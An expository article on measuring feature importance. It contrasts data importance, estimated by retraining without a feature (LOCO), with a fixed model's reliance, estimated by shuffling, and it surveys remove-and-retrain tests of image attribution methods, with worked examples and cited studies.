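# What a model uses versus what the data contains when measuring feature importance

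## Two questions about a feature, and why their answers differ

Feature importance measures how much a piece of information matters to a prediction. Biologists use it to look for genes associated with a disease, and banks use it to explain why a credit model turned an applicant down. The term covers two quantities that can differ completely. Data importance is how much worse the best obtainable model predicts when the feature is unavailable. Reliance is how much worse a given trained model predicts when someone alters the feature without changing the model. *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (Bladen, Cutler and Wisler, 2025) calls this a fundamental ambiguity in the term.

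### Models, losses and features

A model here is a function f that takes the features of a case, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, and returns a prediction of an outcome Y. A loss measures how far the prediction is from the actual outcome. Under squared error, predicting 5 when the outcome is 7 gives a loss of 4. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights, until the average loss over many examples is low. The examples come from a population called the training distribution, which determines how often each value of a feature occurs and which values occur together. A model's loss usually means its average over that distribution, unless a particular example is specified.

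Two features are correlated when knowing one helps to guess the other, as height helps to guess weight. Features are redundant when the same information is available from more than one of them. Redundancy causes much of the disagreement between data importance and reliance.

In a table of data a feature is a column, but a feature can also sit inside a neural network. Such a network computes its output in layers, and the intermediate numbers it produces for a given input are its activations. Large language models are neural networks of a type called the transformer. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of d numbers for each token position. Researchers call this list the residual stream. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for studying language models from the inside, gives the update that each layer makes to the list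 x:

x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

The attention step consists of several attention heads. Each head combines information from the current and earlier positions and adds the result at the current one, whereas the MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains. Because every part adds to the same list, the list at any depth is the sum of the starting values and all contributions so far. A researcher can therefore replace one head's contribution and keep the others. The sum is an approximation because real transformers also rescale the list between steps, a detail that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also omits.

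A list of d numbers is a point in a d-dimensional space, and many researchers think that networks represent concepts as directions in that space. How far an activation lies along the direction for "French text", for example, would show how strongly the network represents the input as French. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin et al., 2026) points out that a large model may have more than d such directions, so they cannot all be independent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes components, where computation happens, from features, the variables that activations represent. A network's design specifies how many attention heads it has, but the claim that a particular direction represents a particular concept is a hypothesis, which needs evidence before the feature's importance means much.

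### The two definitions

For a feature j,

data importance of j = (lowest loss obtainable without j) − (lowest loss obtainable with j).

*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) defines "risk-based relevance" this way. *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance* (Zhao and Williamson, 2026) calls the same difference "intrinsic importance", and *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, 2026) calls it "conditional importance". Each term in the formula is a minimum over all the models the analyst allows, so the difference doesn't depend on any particular trained model. It cannot be negative, because the models with access to j include those that don't use it.

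Data importance depends on which models the analyst allows. Raskutti and colleagues give a case in which X1 is uniform between −1 and 1, X2 is the square of X1, and Y equals X2. A flexible model can compute X2 from X1, so removing X2 does not raise its loss. If the analyst allows only linear models, removing X2 raises the lowest loss from 0 to 4/45, because the best straight line through the parabola is flat. With a restricted class of models, then, data importance partly measures how convenient a feature's format is. The examples that follow do not restrict the models.

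Data importance also counts only what a feature adds to all the others. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Y equals X1 and X2 is a slightly noisy copy of X1. X2 predicts Y well on its own, but its data importance is zero because X1 already provides all the information X2 has about Y. In practice nobody can compute the two minima exactly, so analysts approximate them by retraining, which means fitting a new model without the feature.

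For a fixed model f,

reliance of f on j = (loss of f with j replaced) − (normal loss of f).

The weights stay fixed. The most common way to replace the values in a data column is shuffling, which gives each case the value that feature j had in another, randomly chosen case. The column keeps its overall spread of values but loses its connection with the outcome and with every other column. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, call the result model reliance. They define it mainly as a ratio, in which 2 means that the loss doubles and 1 means no reliance, and note that the difference works in much the same way. The difference has the advantage of being in the same units as data importance. Inside a network, the formula is the same, with an activation in place of a column, but choosing the replacement value is harder.

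### A copied column

Let X1 have mean 3 and variance 1, and let X2 be an exact copy of X1. The outcome Y is X1 plus mean-zero noise that is independent of X1. The loss is squared error, and the trained model is f = x1, which has no term for X2. Its expected loss equals the variance of the noise, which is the lowest any model can achieve.

If we now delete X1 and retrain, the new model is f = x2, which makes exactly the same predictions. The loss does not change, so the data importance of X1 is 0.

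Shuffling X1 instead, with the original f = x1, gives each case the value X1′ of some other case, so the model's error is the noise plus the difference X1 − X1′. The two values are independent and each has variance 1, so their difference has mean zero and variance 2. The loss therefore rises by 2, which is the reliance of f on X1. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, prove that, in general, for a linear model fitted by least squares, shuffling a feature increases the expected loss by twice its squared coefficient times its variance. The mean of 3 affects neither result, though it would affect the loss if we replaced X1 with zero.

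Both numbers are right. In the data, X1 is redundant for anyone who has X2, but the model f doesn't use X2. If X1 and X2 were readings from two sensors and the first sensor broke, f would start to fail immediately, even though X2 was still correct. An engineer could fix the problem completely by retraining the model.

Data importance does not determine reliance even roughly. Consider all models of the form f = a·x1 + (1 − a)·x2. Since the columns are identical, every one of these models has the same loss as the original. Shuffling X1 raises the loss by 2a², which is 2 for the original model, 0.5 for an even split, 0 for a model that uses only the copy, and 8 for f = 2x1 − x2. Many models can therefore predict equally well while depending on different information. Fisher and colleagues name this situation after the film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses describe one encounter differently.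 They also reject the increase in loss after retraining without the feature as a measure of reliance, because it depends on two models and does not show how much either relies on the feature. They call this increase "algorithm reliance" because the same procedure fitted both models.

A data importance of 0 also doesn't mean that the information is worthless. X2 scores 0 by the same argument, yet removing both columns raises the lowest possible loss by 1, because the best remaining option is to predict 3 every time. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) criticize removing features one at a time for this reason in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, noting that two perfectly correlated features with a lot of predictive power would both look unimportant.

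The gap between the two measures grows gradually as features overlap more, with an exact copy as the extreme case. Bladen and colleagues analysed linear regression with features built from overlapping components, where the degree of overlap Δ runs from 0 (independent columns) towards 1 (identical columns). When the model is retrained without a feature, the square root of the increase in error is roughly the feature's coefficient times 1 − Δ, so it falls steadily towards zero as Δ approaches 1. When the feature is shuffled instead, the increase in error depends on its coefficient and variance, and not directly on correlation.

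Some statisticians would not accept the 0. *Feature Importance* (2023) argues that a feature's importance cannot be estimated when the feature is perfectly correlated with the others. By importance, it means how much worse a model retrained without the feature would predict if the feature were independent of the others. The argument seems right about that quantity, because it cannot be estimated from data in which the columns always agree. But 0 still answers the narrower practical question of whether anyone with access to X2 would predict worse without X1.

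### Used and informative are separate properties

A feature is informative if it helps predict Y, alone or together with other features. The definition includes combinations because of cases like one in Ewald and colleagues, where X1 and X2 are independent coin flips and Y records whether they differ. Neither flip alone helps predict Y, but the two together determine it. The model f uses a feature if changing that feature while holding the others fixed can change the output of f. A feature can be informative and used, informative but unused, uninformative but used, or neither.

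| Feature X1 is | Data | Model | Data importance | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| used and informative | Y = X1 + noise, no copy | f = x1 | 1 | 2 |
| unused but informative | Y = X1 + noise, no copy | f = 3 | 1 | 0 |
| used but uninformative | Y independent of X1, X2 = X1 | f = x1 − x2 | 0 | 2 |
| unused and uninformative | Y independent of X1, X2 = X1 | f = 0 | 0 | 0 |

A feature that is both used and informative gets two different scores even when the data contains no copy of it. The best model without X1 predicts the mean, which raises the expected squared error by the variance of X1. Shuffling X1 in the fixed model f = x1 raises the error by twice that variance, because the model still uses the shuffled values as if they were correct, so their variation adds to that of the true values.

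An informative feature may go unused because the model was trained badly, as with the model that always predicts 3. It may also go unused in an optimal model. Ewald and colleagues describe an outcome Y whose average depends on X2 and whose spread depends on X1. Predicting the average minimizes expected squared error, so f = x2 is optimal and shuffling X1 doesn't increase the error, although X1 carries information about Y. Under a loss that scored the whole predicted distribution, X1 would have positive data importance.

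Ewald and colleagues give an example of a feature that is used but uninformative. Y and X1 are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, X2 is an exact copy of X1, and the model is f = x1 − x2. On the original data the two terms cancel, so the model always predicts 0. That is the best possible prediction of Y, and its loss is 1, the variance of Y. Shuffling X1 to get X1′ breaks the match between the columns. The prediction becomes X1′ − X2, and the error becomes Y − X1′ + X2, a sum of three independent terms with variance 1 each. The loss rises from 1 to 3, so the model's reliance on X1 is 2, even though X1 doesn't help predict Y.

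Ordinary training can produce something similar. In a simulation with 10,000 observations, Ewald and colleagues fitted a linear model with interaction terms to data in which X1 and X2 were almost identical and unrelated to Y. The fitted model contained the term 0.36x1 − 0.36x2. This term is close to zero on unshuffled data, and the model's test error was about 0.01. By the rule for linear models, shuffling X1 would add roughly 0.26 to the error through that term alone.

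X1 has the same scores here as in the copied-column example, a data importance of 0 and a reliance of 2, even though it was the whole basis of the prediction there and contributes nothing here. Running both tests on X1 therefore would not distinguish the two cases. Removing both columns and retraining would, because the loss goes up by 1 in the copied example and does not change in this one. The function f = x1 − x2 does depend on X1, although one could object that it does not really use X1 because its output never varies on data that actually occur. The output would change as soon as the two columns differed.

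### An auditor and a scientist

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, contrast a bank that refuses a loan with a biologist who studies leukaemia. The refused applicant wants to know what led the bank's model to its decision. Learning that another model could have done as well without a given fact does not help the applicant, because that model did not make the decision. An auditor of a deployed system is in the same position. Fisher and colleagues asked whether COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk of reoffending, depended on race or sex. Retraining a model without race and finding it equally accurate would not have answered that question. Because they had no access to COMPAS itself, they studied a class of flexible models that reproduced its scores fairly well, and concluded that race, sex and their proxies were probably not the dominant factors.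 The conclusion assumes that at least one well-performing model in the class relies on those features as much as COMPAS does.

The biologist cares about the fitted model mainly as a tool for learning about the disease. Chen and colleagues took real gene-expression measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that sets many coefficients to zero and tends to keep only some genes from a correlated group. The model's reliance on an omitted gene is 0, even if that gene is a true cause and the model kept a correlated gene instead. A ranking that spread credit across correlated genes found more of the 40 than a ranking faithful to the model.

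Measuring data importance one gene at a time would also be a problem here, because a gene with a near-copy scores close to 0. One remedy is to remove related features together. Zhao and Williamson did this with about 800 features of HIV-1 proteins from 611 viruses to learn which regions carry information about susceptibility to an antibody. The groups covering the antibody's binding footprint, the sites where the virus binds to the CD4 receptor, and the exposed surface scored among the highest. But the single-feature number is the right one for a doctor deciding whether a blood test is worth ordering. If the other tests already contain the information, a data importance of 0 is a good reason to skip the test.

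The auditor's choice is less clear when the concern is the information in a column rather than the column itself. In the copied example, the model f = x2 does not rely on X1 but makes every prediction from the information X1 contains. Chen and colleagues show a milder version with US health survey data. They trained a linear model of mortality without body mass index, so its reliance on that column was 0, but the model included waist circumference and other features correlated with body mass index. An attribution method that accounted for those correlations gave body mass index some of the credit.

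## Training a new model without the feature

The most direct way to estimate data importance is to train one model with the feature and another without it, then compare their losses. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) turned this idea into a statistical procedure called leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO ("covariate" is another word for feature).

### How LOCO works

To score feature j, an analyst takes five steps:

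1. Split the data at random into a training part and a held-out part.
2. Train a model f on the training part, using every feature.
3. Delete column j and run the same training procedure on the same cases, which gives a second model, f₋ⱼ.
4. Compute the loss of both models on each held-out case.
5. Average the differences:

LOCOⱼ = (held-out loss of f₋ⱼ) − (held-out loss of f)

The comparison needs held-out cases because almost any extra column appears to help on the training data by giving the model more to memorize. On held-out data, a useless column scores around zero. Removing a distracting column may slightly improve a model's predictions, so the score can be negative, although data importance itself cannot.

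The 2016 paper tested the method on simulated data with 200 cases and 500 independent features, of which only 5 affected the outcome. A lasso fitted to half the cases kept 17 features: the 5 real ones and 12 chosen by chance. The researchers then refitted the lasso 17 times, leaving out one of these features each time, and measured the median increase in absolute error on the other half of the data. They used the median because a few extreme cases can dominate a mean. The confidence intervals for the 5 real features were well above zero, while those for the other 12 were around zero.

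The retrained model may not resemble the original. *Bootstrapping and Sample Splitting For High-Dimensional, Assumption-Free Inference* (2016) points out that a procedure that selects k features may choose quite different ones without column j, so the two models may share far fewer than k − 1 features.

A variant called permute-and-relearn shuffles the column before the second training run instead of deleting it. Mentch and Hooker (2021), in *Bridging Breiman's Brook*, recommend this for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, because the number of columns can itself affect a forest's predictions and shuffling keeps that number the same. They describe cases in which adding columns of pure noise made forests substantially more accurate. Deleting those columns and retraining would correctly show that they help. If the noise is unrelated to everything else, permute-and-relearn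 should give a score near zero, because it only replaces one set of noise with another.

### What the score estimates

Under squared error, the best prediction is the average outcome among cases with the same feature values. Let μ be that average given all the features, and μ₋ⱼ the average given all of them except j. The data importance of j is the expected value of (μ − μ₋ⱼ)². Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, write the same quantity as the variance that remains in μ when every feature except j is known. In the copied-column example, X2 determines X1, so no variance remains and the data importance of X1 is 0. Without the copy, it is 1.

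For a model that outputs probabilities, cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. Under this loss, the data importance of j is the amount of information about Y that j adds to the other features, known as conditional mutual information.

Ewald and colleagues use these facts to show that, when both models are optimal, a non-zero LOCO score under either loss means that j and Y are dependent given all the other features. A score of zero means that they are independent given the other features if the loss is cross-entropy, but not necessarily if it is squared error, because a feature that affects only the spread of the outcome, as in the earlier example, also scores zero.

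Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, extend data importance to groups of features and to other measures of performance. Let V(f) measure how well a function f predicts in the whole population, with higher values being better. The importance of a group of features s is

ψₛ = V(best function of all features) − V(best function that ignores s).

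A group can consist of a single feature. V can be the share of variance explained (R²), the share of correct classifications, or another measure, and the choice can determine whether a feature counts as important at all. Suppose a disease has a probability of 0.6 in patients with one value of a genetic marker and 0.9 in patients with the other, and the two values are equally common. The best yes-or-no prediction is "yes" for everyone, so the marker adds nothing to classification accuracy, but it explains 12% of the variance in who has the disease.

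This definition is still in use, for example in *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification* (2026). But *Nonparametric Assessment of Variable Selection and Ranking Algorithms* (2023) notes that although the definition doesn't depend on an algorithm, estimating the importance from data requires choosing one. Williamson and colleagues recommend cross-fitting, which divides the data into several parts, trains on all but one, evaluates on the part left out, and repeats until each part has been left out once. Every case then contributes to the evaluation, and no model is evaluated on its own training data.

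### Redundant features

LOCO gives both copies of a duplicated column a score of zero, so an analyst who uses it to discard features should rescore after each deletion or test related features as a group. Choosing the groups usually takes knowledge of the subject, because even 20 features form 190 pairs and more than a million possible groups.

Near-copies of a feature cause a milder version of the problem. In the simulation by Ewald and colleagues, X3 and X5 are independent with variance 1, and X4 is X3 plus noise with standard deviation 0.1. The outcome Y is X4 + X5 + X4·X5 plus noise with the same standard deviation, so the lowest possible squared error is 0.01. Removing X5 raises the error by about 2.01. Removing X4 raises it by only about 0.02, even though the formula for Y uses X4, not X3. Ewald and colleagues count X5 as the only feature associated with Y given the others. Strictly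 speaking, X4 is associated too, and the error triples without it, but its bar would be barely visible on a chart scaled to X5.

Du and colleagues consider these measures well suited to choosing which features to collect, as with the doctor's blood test, but less suited to describing which of several correlated measurements carry the predictive signal.

### Imperfect training

Data importance is defined over the best models, but LOCO compares the models that a particular training procedure finds. For example, suppose the outcome is whether two coin flips differ. Each flip has a data importance of 0.25 under squared error, because without it the best prediction is always 0.5. A linear model with no interaction term predicts about 0.5 even when it has both flips, so LOCO with that model gives each flip a score near zero.

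The same thing can happen with flexible models and real data. Mentch and Hooker describe a study of whether daily maximum temperature affects when tree swallows migrate in autumn, based on 25,727 birdwatching records from six wildlife refuges on the US east coast. Temperature follows the date so closely that it showed little predictive value. The researchers replaced it with the difference from the average temperature for that day and place, then compared tree ensembles trained with this new column intact and with it shuffled. They found strong evidence of an effect in four of the refuges. A perfect model could have computed the difference from temperature, date and place, but the new column made the signal easier for the trees to use.

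Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, show exactly how imperfect training enters the score. A model's excess loss is the amount by which its expected loss exceeds the lowest possible loss for the features it has. Then

error in LOCOⱼ = (excess loss of f₋ⱼ) − (excess loss of f) + sampling error.

The sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of cases n grows. The excess losses of the two models may shrink more slowly, and they cancel only if they are equal. If f has a larger excess loss than f₋ⱼ, the feature looks less important than it is.

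Williamson and colleagues could ignore the excess losses in their theory because they assumed that the trained model's error relative to the best model shrinks faster than n^(−1/4). Paillard and colleagues doubt that large neural networks meet this condition. They cite rates slower than n^(−1/(d+2)) for d features. With 20 features, that is slower than n^(−1/22), a rate at which halving the error takes about four million times as much data. Networks can do better when the data has a simpler underlying structure, but Paillard and colleagues think they are unlikely to do well enough to meet the condition.

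Part of the excess loss is random, because training usually starts from random weights and two runs on the same data give different models. Suppose that the held-out loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01, and that removing a feature raises the loss by 0.005 on average. The difference between one run with the feature and one run without it then has a standard deviation of about 0.014, nearly three times the effect. Averaging over 32 runs of each kind would reduce the standard deviation to 0.0025, half the effect. Even without repeats, LOCO needs one training run per feature in addition to the run with all of them, which is practical for a small table of data but not for a large language model.

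Testing whether a feature has exactly zero importance is also difficult. If the feature is useless, the models trained with and without it approach the same function as the data grows, and the difference between their losses approaches zero on every case. An ordinary t-test compares the average difference with the spread of the differences, but here the spread also approaches zero and the test's usual approximation fails. Williamson and colleagues estimate the two losses on separate parts of the data so that normal sampling variation remains in the comparison. Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial (2026) note in *Semi-knockoffs* that in practice this greatly reduces statistical power, so the test misses many features that matter.

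Williamson and colleagues also offer a test of whether importance exceeds a chosen threshold. This is the more useful test in many applications, because with enough data even a trivial importance becomes statistically significant.

### The range of reliance among good models

Equally good models can rely on a feature to very different degrees. Fisher and colleagues proposed measuring this spread with model class reliance. The analyst chooses a class of models, a reference model and a tolerance ε, then considers every model in the class whose expected loss is at most ε above the reference model's. Model class reliance is the lowest and highest reliance on the feature within that set.

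In the copied-column example, every model that puts a weight of w on X1 and 1 − w on X2 belongs to the set, even when ε is 0. If the model class limits w to values between 0 and 1, reliance on X1 runs from 0 to 2. If the class allows any w, reliance has no upper limit, because a model can put an arbitrarily large positive weight on X1 and offset it with a negative weight on X2.

The range narrows as the features become less correlated. Suppose X2 has the same mean and variance as X1 and a correlation of ρ with it, and Y is still X1 plus independent noise. A model with weight w then has an excess loss of 2(1 − w)²(1 − ρ), and its reliance on X1 is 2w(1 − ρ + ρw). With a tolerance of 0.02, every w from 0 to 1 qualifies when ρ is 0.99, so reliance still ranges from 0 to 2. When ρ is 0.5, w must be at least about 0.86, so reliance ranges only from about 1.6 to 2.

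According to Fisher and colleagues, if the highest reliance in the range is low, no good model in the class depends much on the feature, and a developer can discard it with little loss of performance. If the lowest reliance is high, every good model in the class relies heavily on the feature, so the feature's quality deserves attention. A wide range means that the data doesn't determine how much a good model relies on the feature, and the answer depends on which model the developer chooses.

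The lowest reliance in the set is closely tied to data importance. Suppose the reference is the best possible model and the model class is unrestricted. If the data importance of X1 is at most ε, the best model without X1 is in the set, and its reliance on X1 is 0. Now suppose the data importance is greater than ε and the loss is squared error. Averaging a model's predictions over the shuffled values of X1 gives a new model that ignores X1, and its loss is no higher than the original model's loss after shuffling. The shuffled loss therefore cannot be lower than the best loss obtainable without X1, so every model in the set has a reliance on X1 of at least the data importance minus ε. Retraining can thus show that all good models must use a feature, but it does not give an upper limit on how much any one of them uses it.

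Finding the two ends of the range requires searching the whole set of models. Fisher and colleagues worked out how to do this for linear models and for a flexible family called kernel models, but left neural networks as an open problem. Paillard and colleagues wrote in 2026 that researchers had estimated how importance is distributed across an entire class only for simple models. Training a network ten times from different starting weights gives ten points inside the range, but the ends could lie well beyond them. An estimated range can also be too wide, because some models that perform well on a limited sample have overfitted it.

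### Averaging models or averaging scores

Someone who wants to learn about the data has to combine these conflicting models. Earlier work recommended scoring each model separately and averaging the scores. Paillard and colleagues argue that it is better to average the models' predictions and then score the combined model, called an ensemble. For LOCO, this means training one ensemble with all the features and another without feature j, then comparing their losses.

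The two approaches give different answers because loss is not a linear function of the predictions. Averaging scores smooths out random variation, but each score still contains the excess losses of its own pair of models, and averaging leaves their typical size unchanged. Averaging predictions reduces the excess losses themselves, since the models' individual mistakes partly cancel. For squared error, Paillard and colleagues find that using an ensemble of B models multiplies the error in the LOCO score by

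r + (1 − r)/B,

where r is the correlation between the models' outputs, leaving sampling error aside. Ten models with a correlation of 0.5 would cut the error to 55% of its former size. The formula seems too optimistic when all the models share a mistake, because averaging cannot remove an error that every member makes.

Paillard and colleagues tested this on three simulated problems with 20 features, using 512 cases and small neural networks. Over 100 repetitions, scoring the ensemble consistently gave more accurate LOCO values than averaging the individual scores, and it better separated relevant features from irrelevant ones. On gene-expression data from breast cancer, it also recovered more of the genes already known to drive the disease.

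Their largest application used blood samples from 46,382 participants in the UK Biobank, a health research database, to find proteins that predict body mass index. From 2,922 proteins they kept the 50 with the strongest individual associations and trained ensembles of ten tree-based models. The ensemble explained 62% of the variance, while its members averaged 54%. It also gave clearer scores to IGFBP-1 and IGFBP-2, two proteins whose levels fall as fat mass rises, whereas the error bars on the averaged scores largely overlapped zero. Scoring all 50 proteins this way takes 51 ensembles of ten models in each of five rounds of cross-validation, or 2,550 training runs.

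## Retraining deep networks to check an explanation

LOCO needs one training run per feature, and a colour photograph 224 pixels wide and high contains about 150,000 numbers. For images, researchers therefore usually use an attribution method, which scores every pixel using a network they have already trained. Those scores need to be tested, but nobody knows the correct ones. Retraining became a popular test, so researchers were using a procedure that measures data importance to judge claims about what a trained network relies on.

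### Scores for pixels

An attribution method scores each feature of a single input, such as a pixel in an image, by how much it raises or lowers the model's output, such as the probability it assigns to "goldfinch". The simplest score is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as the pixel changes. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) explains that the gradient can mislead because, once a network is confident, small changes to a pixel may barely affect the output even if the network depends heavily on that pixel.

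Integrated gradients deals with this by choosing a baseline image that represents missing information, often a black one, and moving from it to the real image in small steps:

score of pixel i = (pixel i − baseline pixel i) × (average gradient along the way)

The scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the two images. But any pixel that matches the baseline gets a score of zero, including the black parts of a killer whale when the baseline is black. Two other common methods are guided backpropagation, which blocks negative values while calculating the gradient, and SmoothGrad, which averages the scores over several noisy copies of the image.

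To test a ranking with little compute, researchers can blank out the highest-scoring pixels and run the same network again. If accuracy falls quickly, it may mean that the ranking is good, or only that the network fails on photographs full of blank pixels, which are off-distribution, meaning unlike the inputs it normally receives.

### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a test called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain):

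1. Train a network on the original images, then use the attribution method to rank the pixels in every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the top-ranked fraction of pixels with the channel mean, which is the average red, green and blue value.
3. Train a new network from random weights on the modified training images and measure its accuracy on the modified test images.
4. Repeat the training five times and average the results.
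5. Compare the accuracy with that after removing the same number of random pixels.

Because the training images now contain blank pixels too, the new network can learn to ignore them. Removing the pixels that a good ranking places highest should reduce the new network's accuracy more than removing random pixels does. Unlike LOCO, ROAR removes different features from different cases.

ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer image classifier, had an accuracy of 76.68% on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. With 90% of the pixels randomly replaced, the original network's accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a retrained network reached 63.53%. Most of the original network's loss in accuracy therefore came from its inability to handle images altered this way. The remaining 10% of the pixels contained most of the information needed to recognize the object.

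Several popular methods did no better than removing pixels at random. Networks retrained on ImageNet without the top-ranked 90% of pixels scored 66.75% with gradients, 68.20% with integrated gradients and 70.38% with guided backpropagation, all higher than with random removal. On Birdsnap, a set of bird photographs, removing the half of pixels ranked highest by SmoothGrad with integrated gradients left accuracy at 66.65%, the same as on unmodified images. Two variants did far better: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy scores before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance. Applied to gradients on ImageNet, they brought accuracy down to 11.09% and 10.41%.

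Hooker and colleagues also tested ROAR on artificial data for which they knew the right ranking. Each case has a hidden value z, and the label records whether z is positive. The 16 features are

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10

where η is a random disturbance common to all the features, ε is separate noise in each, and a and d are fixed lists of 16 numbers. Only the first four numbers in a are non-zero, so only four features contain z. The researchers fitted a linear model and removed features in the worst order, starting with the 12 that do not contain z. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly and made this ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the features were gone and the informative four began to disappear.

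They concluded that the test without retraining had gone wrong. But the formula suggests that the test had also detected the fixed model's real reliance on the other 12 features. The disturbance η is much larger than the signal, and a least-squares model can use those features to estimate η and subtract it. A new model can cancel η using the four informative features alone, so the other 12 have little data importance.

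### A new model as judge of the old one

An obvious objection to ROAR is that it evaluates an explanation of one network by training another. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged this and considered what each outcome would mean. If accuracy drops after removal, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network as well. If it does not drop, either those pixels were not informative to the original network or other pixels contain the same information. They argued that removing several fractions of the pixels would expose this redundancy, because accuracy would fall sharply once the last copy of the information was removed.

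The reply doesn't establish what a particular network uses, though it is reasonable as a rule of thumb, since two networks with the same design and similar data will often learn similar things. In the copied-column example, a correct explanation of f = x1 ranks X1 first, but removing X1 and retraining doesn't reduce accuracy, so the correct explanation gets no credit under ROAR. Hooker and colleagues themselves warned that when a model ignores some of its inputs, a random ranking can score better than the best possible one unless the analyst recalculates the ranking after each retraining.

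Testing several fractions does not always help with redundancy either. Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, built data with 64 features, each averaging 1 in one class and −1 in the other. They added more and more noise to a correct explanation, but ROAR's results hardly changed. Any few features were enough to identify the class, so accuracy would fall only when nearly all of them were gone, regardless of the order in which they were removed. Their alternative shifts each image along the direction given by the explanation and uses an image-generating model to make the result look natural again.

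### Information in the shape of the hole

Removing pixels can also add information. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or right of an image, and a good explanation marks the object. After the object's pixels are removed, a new network can give the right answer from the position of the blank area. Rong, Leemann and colleagues measured this effect in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022), using CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They trained a network only on masks, which show which pixels an explanation selected but not their values. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

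They proposed filling each gap with a slightly noisy blend of the neighbouring pixels, which makes the mask harder to detect. This made results much more consistent. They ranked eight attribution methods by removing the most important pixels first, then again by removing the least important first. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 with the usual fixed value and 0.61 with the blended filling. Rankings with and without retraining also agreed closely (0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders of removal), so they dropped the retraining, which reduced computation by about 99%.

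A different criticism relies on the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. Blurring an attribution map uses neither the image nor the network, so the blurred map cannot contain more information about the network than the original. Yet Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that one kind of blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and another in 74. The improvement was about as common with the blended filling.

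They also prove that a ranking can improve its score while losing all information about the model. Let X1 and X2 be independent coin flips and let Y equal X1. An explanation that ranks X1 first for some models and X2 first for others contains some information about each model. A rule that always ranks X1 first contains none, but it gets a better ROAR score because ROAR then always removes the column that determines Y.

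Blurring might sometimes make importance scores more accurate, since averaging neighbouring scores can reduce noise. But noise reduction cannot explain a result from Song and colleagues, who removed half the pixels from each image in a set of bird photographs, choosing them at random without using the network. Retrained accuracy was 71% when the missing pixels were scattered and 28% when they formed a single random rectangle. Compact holes are harder to fill in from the surroundings, so methods that produce them score better under ROAR. This may account for part of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which Hooker and colleagues noticed tended to remove whole objects.

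Researchers continue to use the test. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, calls it one of the more defensible criteria because it controls for distribution shift, though the computation it requires has limited it to small experiments. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that removing half the pixels chosen by a new method reduced the retrained model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 30%, lower than with competing methods. The paper concludes that the new method is the best at finding the features essential to the model's decisions. That conclusion needs further evidence, because smoother attribution maps could produce the same result.

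### Residual information and the sign issue

In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) ask why methods with good theoretical support do worse than random under ROAR. They argue that ROAR requires an explanation to identify every pixel that could help with the task, but an explanation can identify only those the model has learned to use. The useful pixels it ignored stay in the images as residual information, and the new network learns from them.

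One source of residual information is called the sign issue. Suppose a visual pattern appears in 40 of 100 images of class A and in 60 of 100 images of class B. Because it is more typical of B, it gets a positive score in the B images and a negative score in the A images. ROAR removes the highest-scoring parts of each image first, so the pattern disappears from B and stays in A. The share of images with the pattern that belong to A rises from 40% to 100%, and a retrained network can use the pattern to recognize A. Cai and colleagues give a general proof that such patterns become more informative, but it relies on an approximation, so the conclusion can fail. For example, if the pattern had appeared in only one image of A, it would be too rare after the removal to help much.

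A pixel can get a negative importance score for a class it supports. Classifiers usually turn raw class scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose two classes, A and B, start with equal raw scores, and a pixel adds 1 to A's score and 2 to B's. The probability of A then falls from 50% to about 27%, because the pixel is stronger evidence for B than for A.

The original ROAR experiments support this diagnosis. Hooker and colleagues squared the scores before ranking them, which discards the sign. Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation then went from worse than random to slightly better than random. Ranking scores by absolute value is therefore a simple remedy, although the problem of redundancy remains.

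### Keeping the top pixels instead

Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the highest-scoring pixels, blank out the rest and measure how well a network can still predict. Keep-and-retrain trains a new network on the modified images. Keep-and-fine-tune continues training the network being explained on some of those images. A faster version updates only the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into class scores. With 10% of the data and 10% as many passes through it, this version is about 100 times faster than full retraining.

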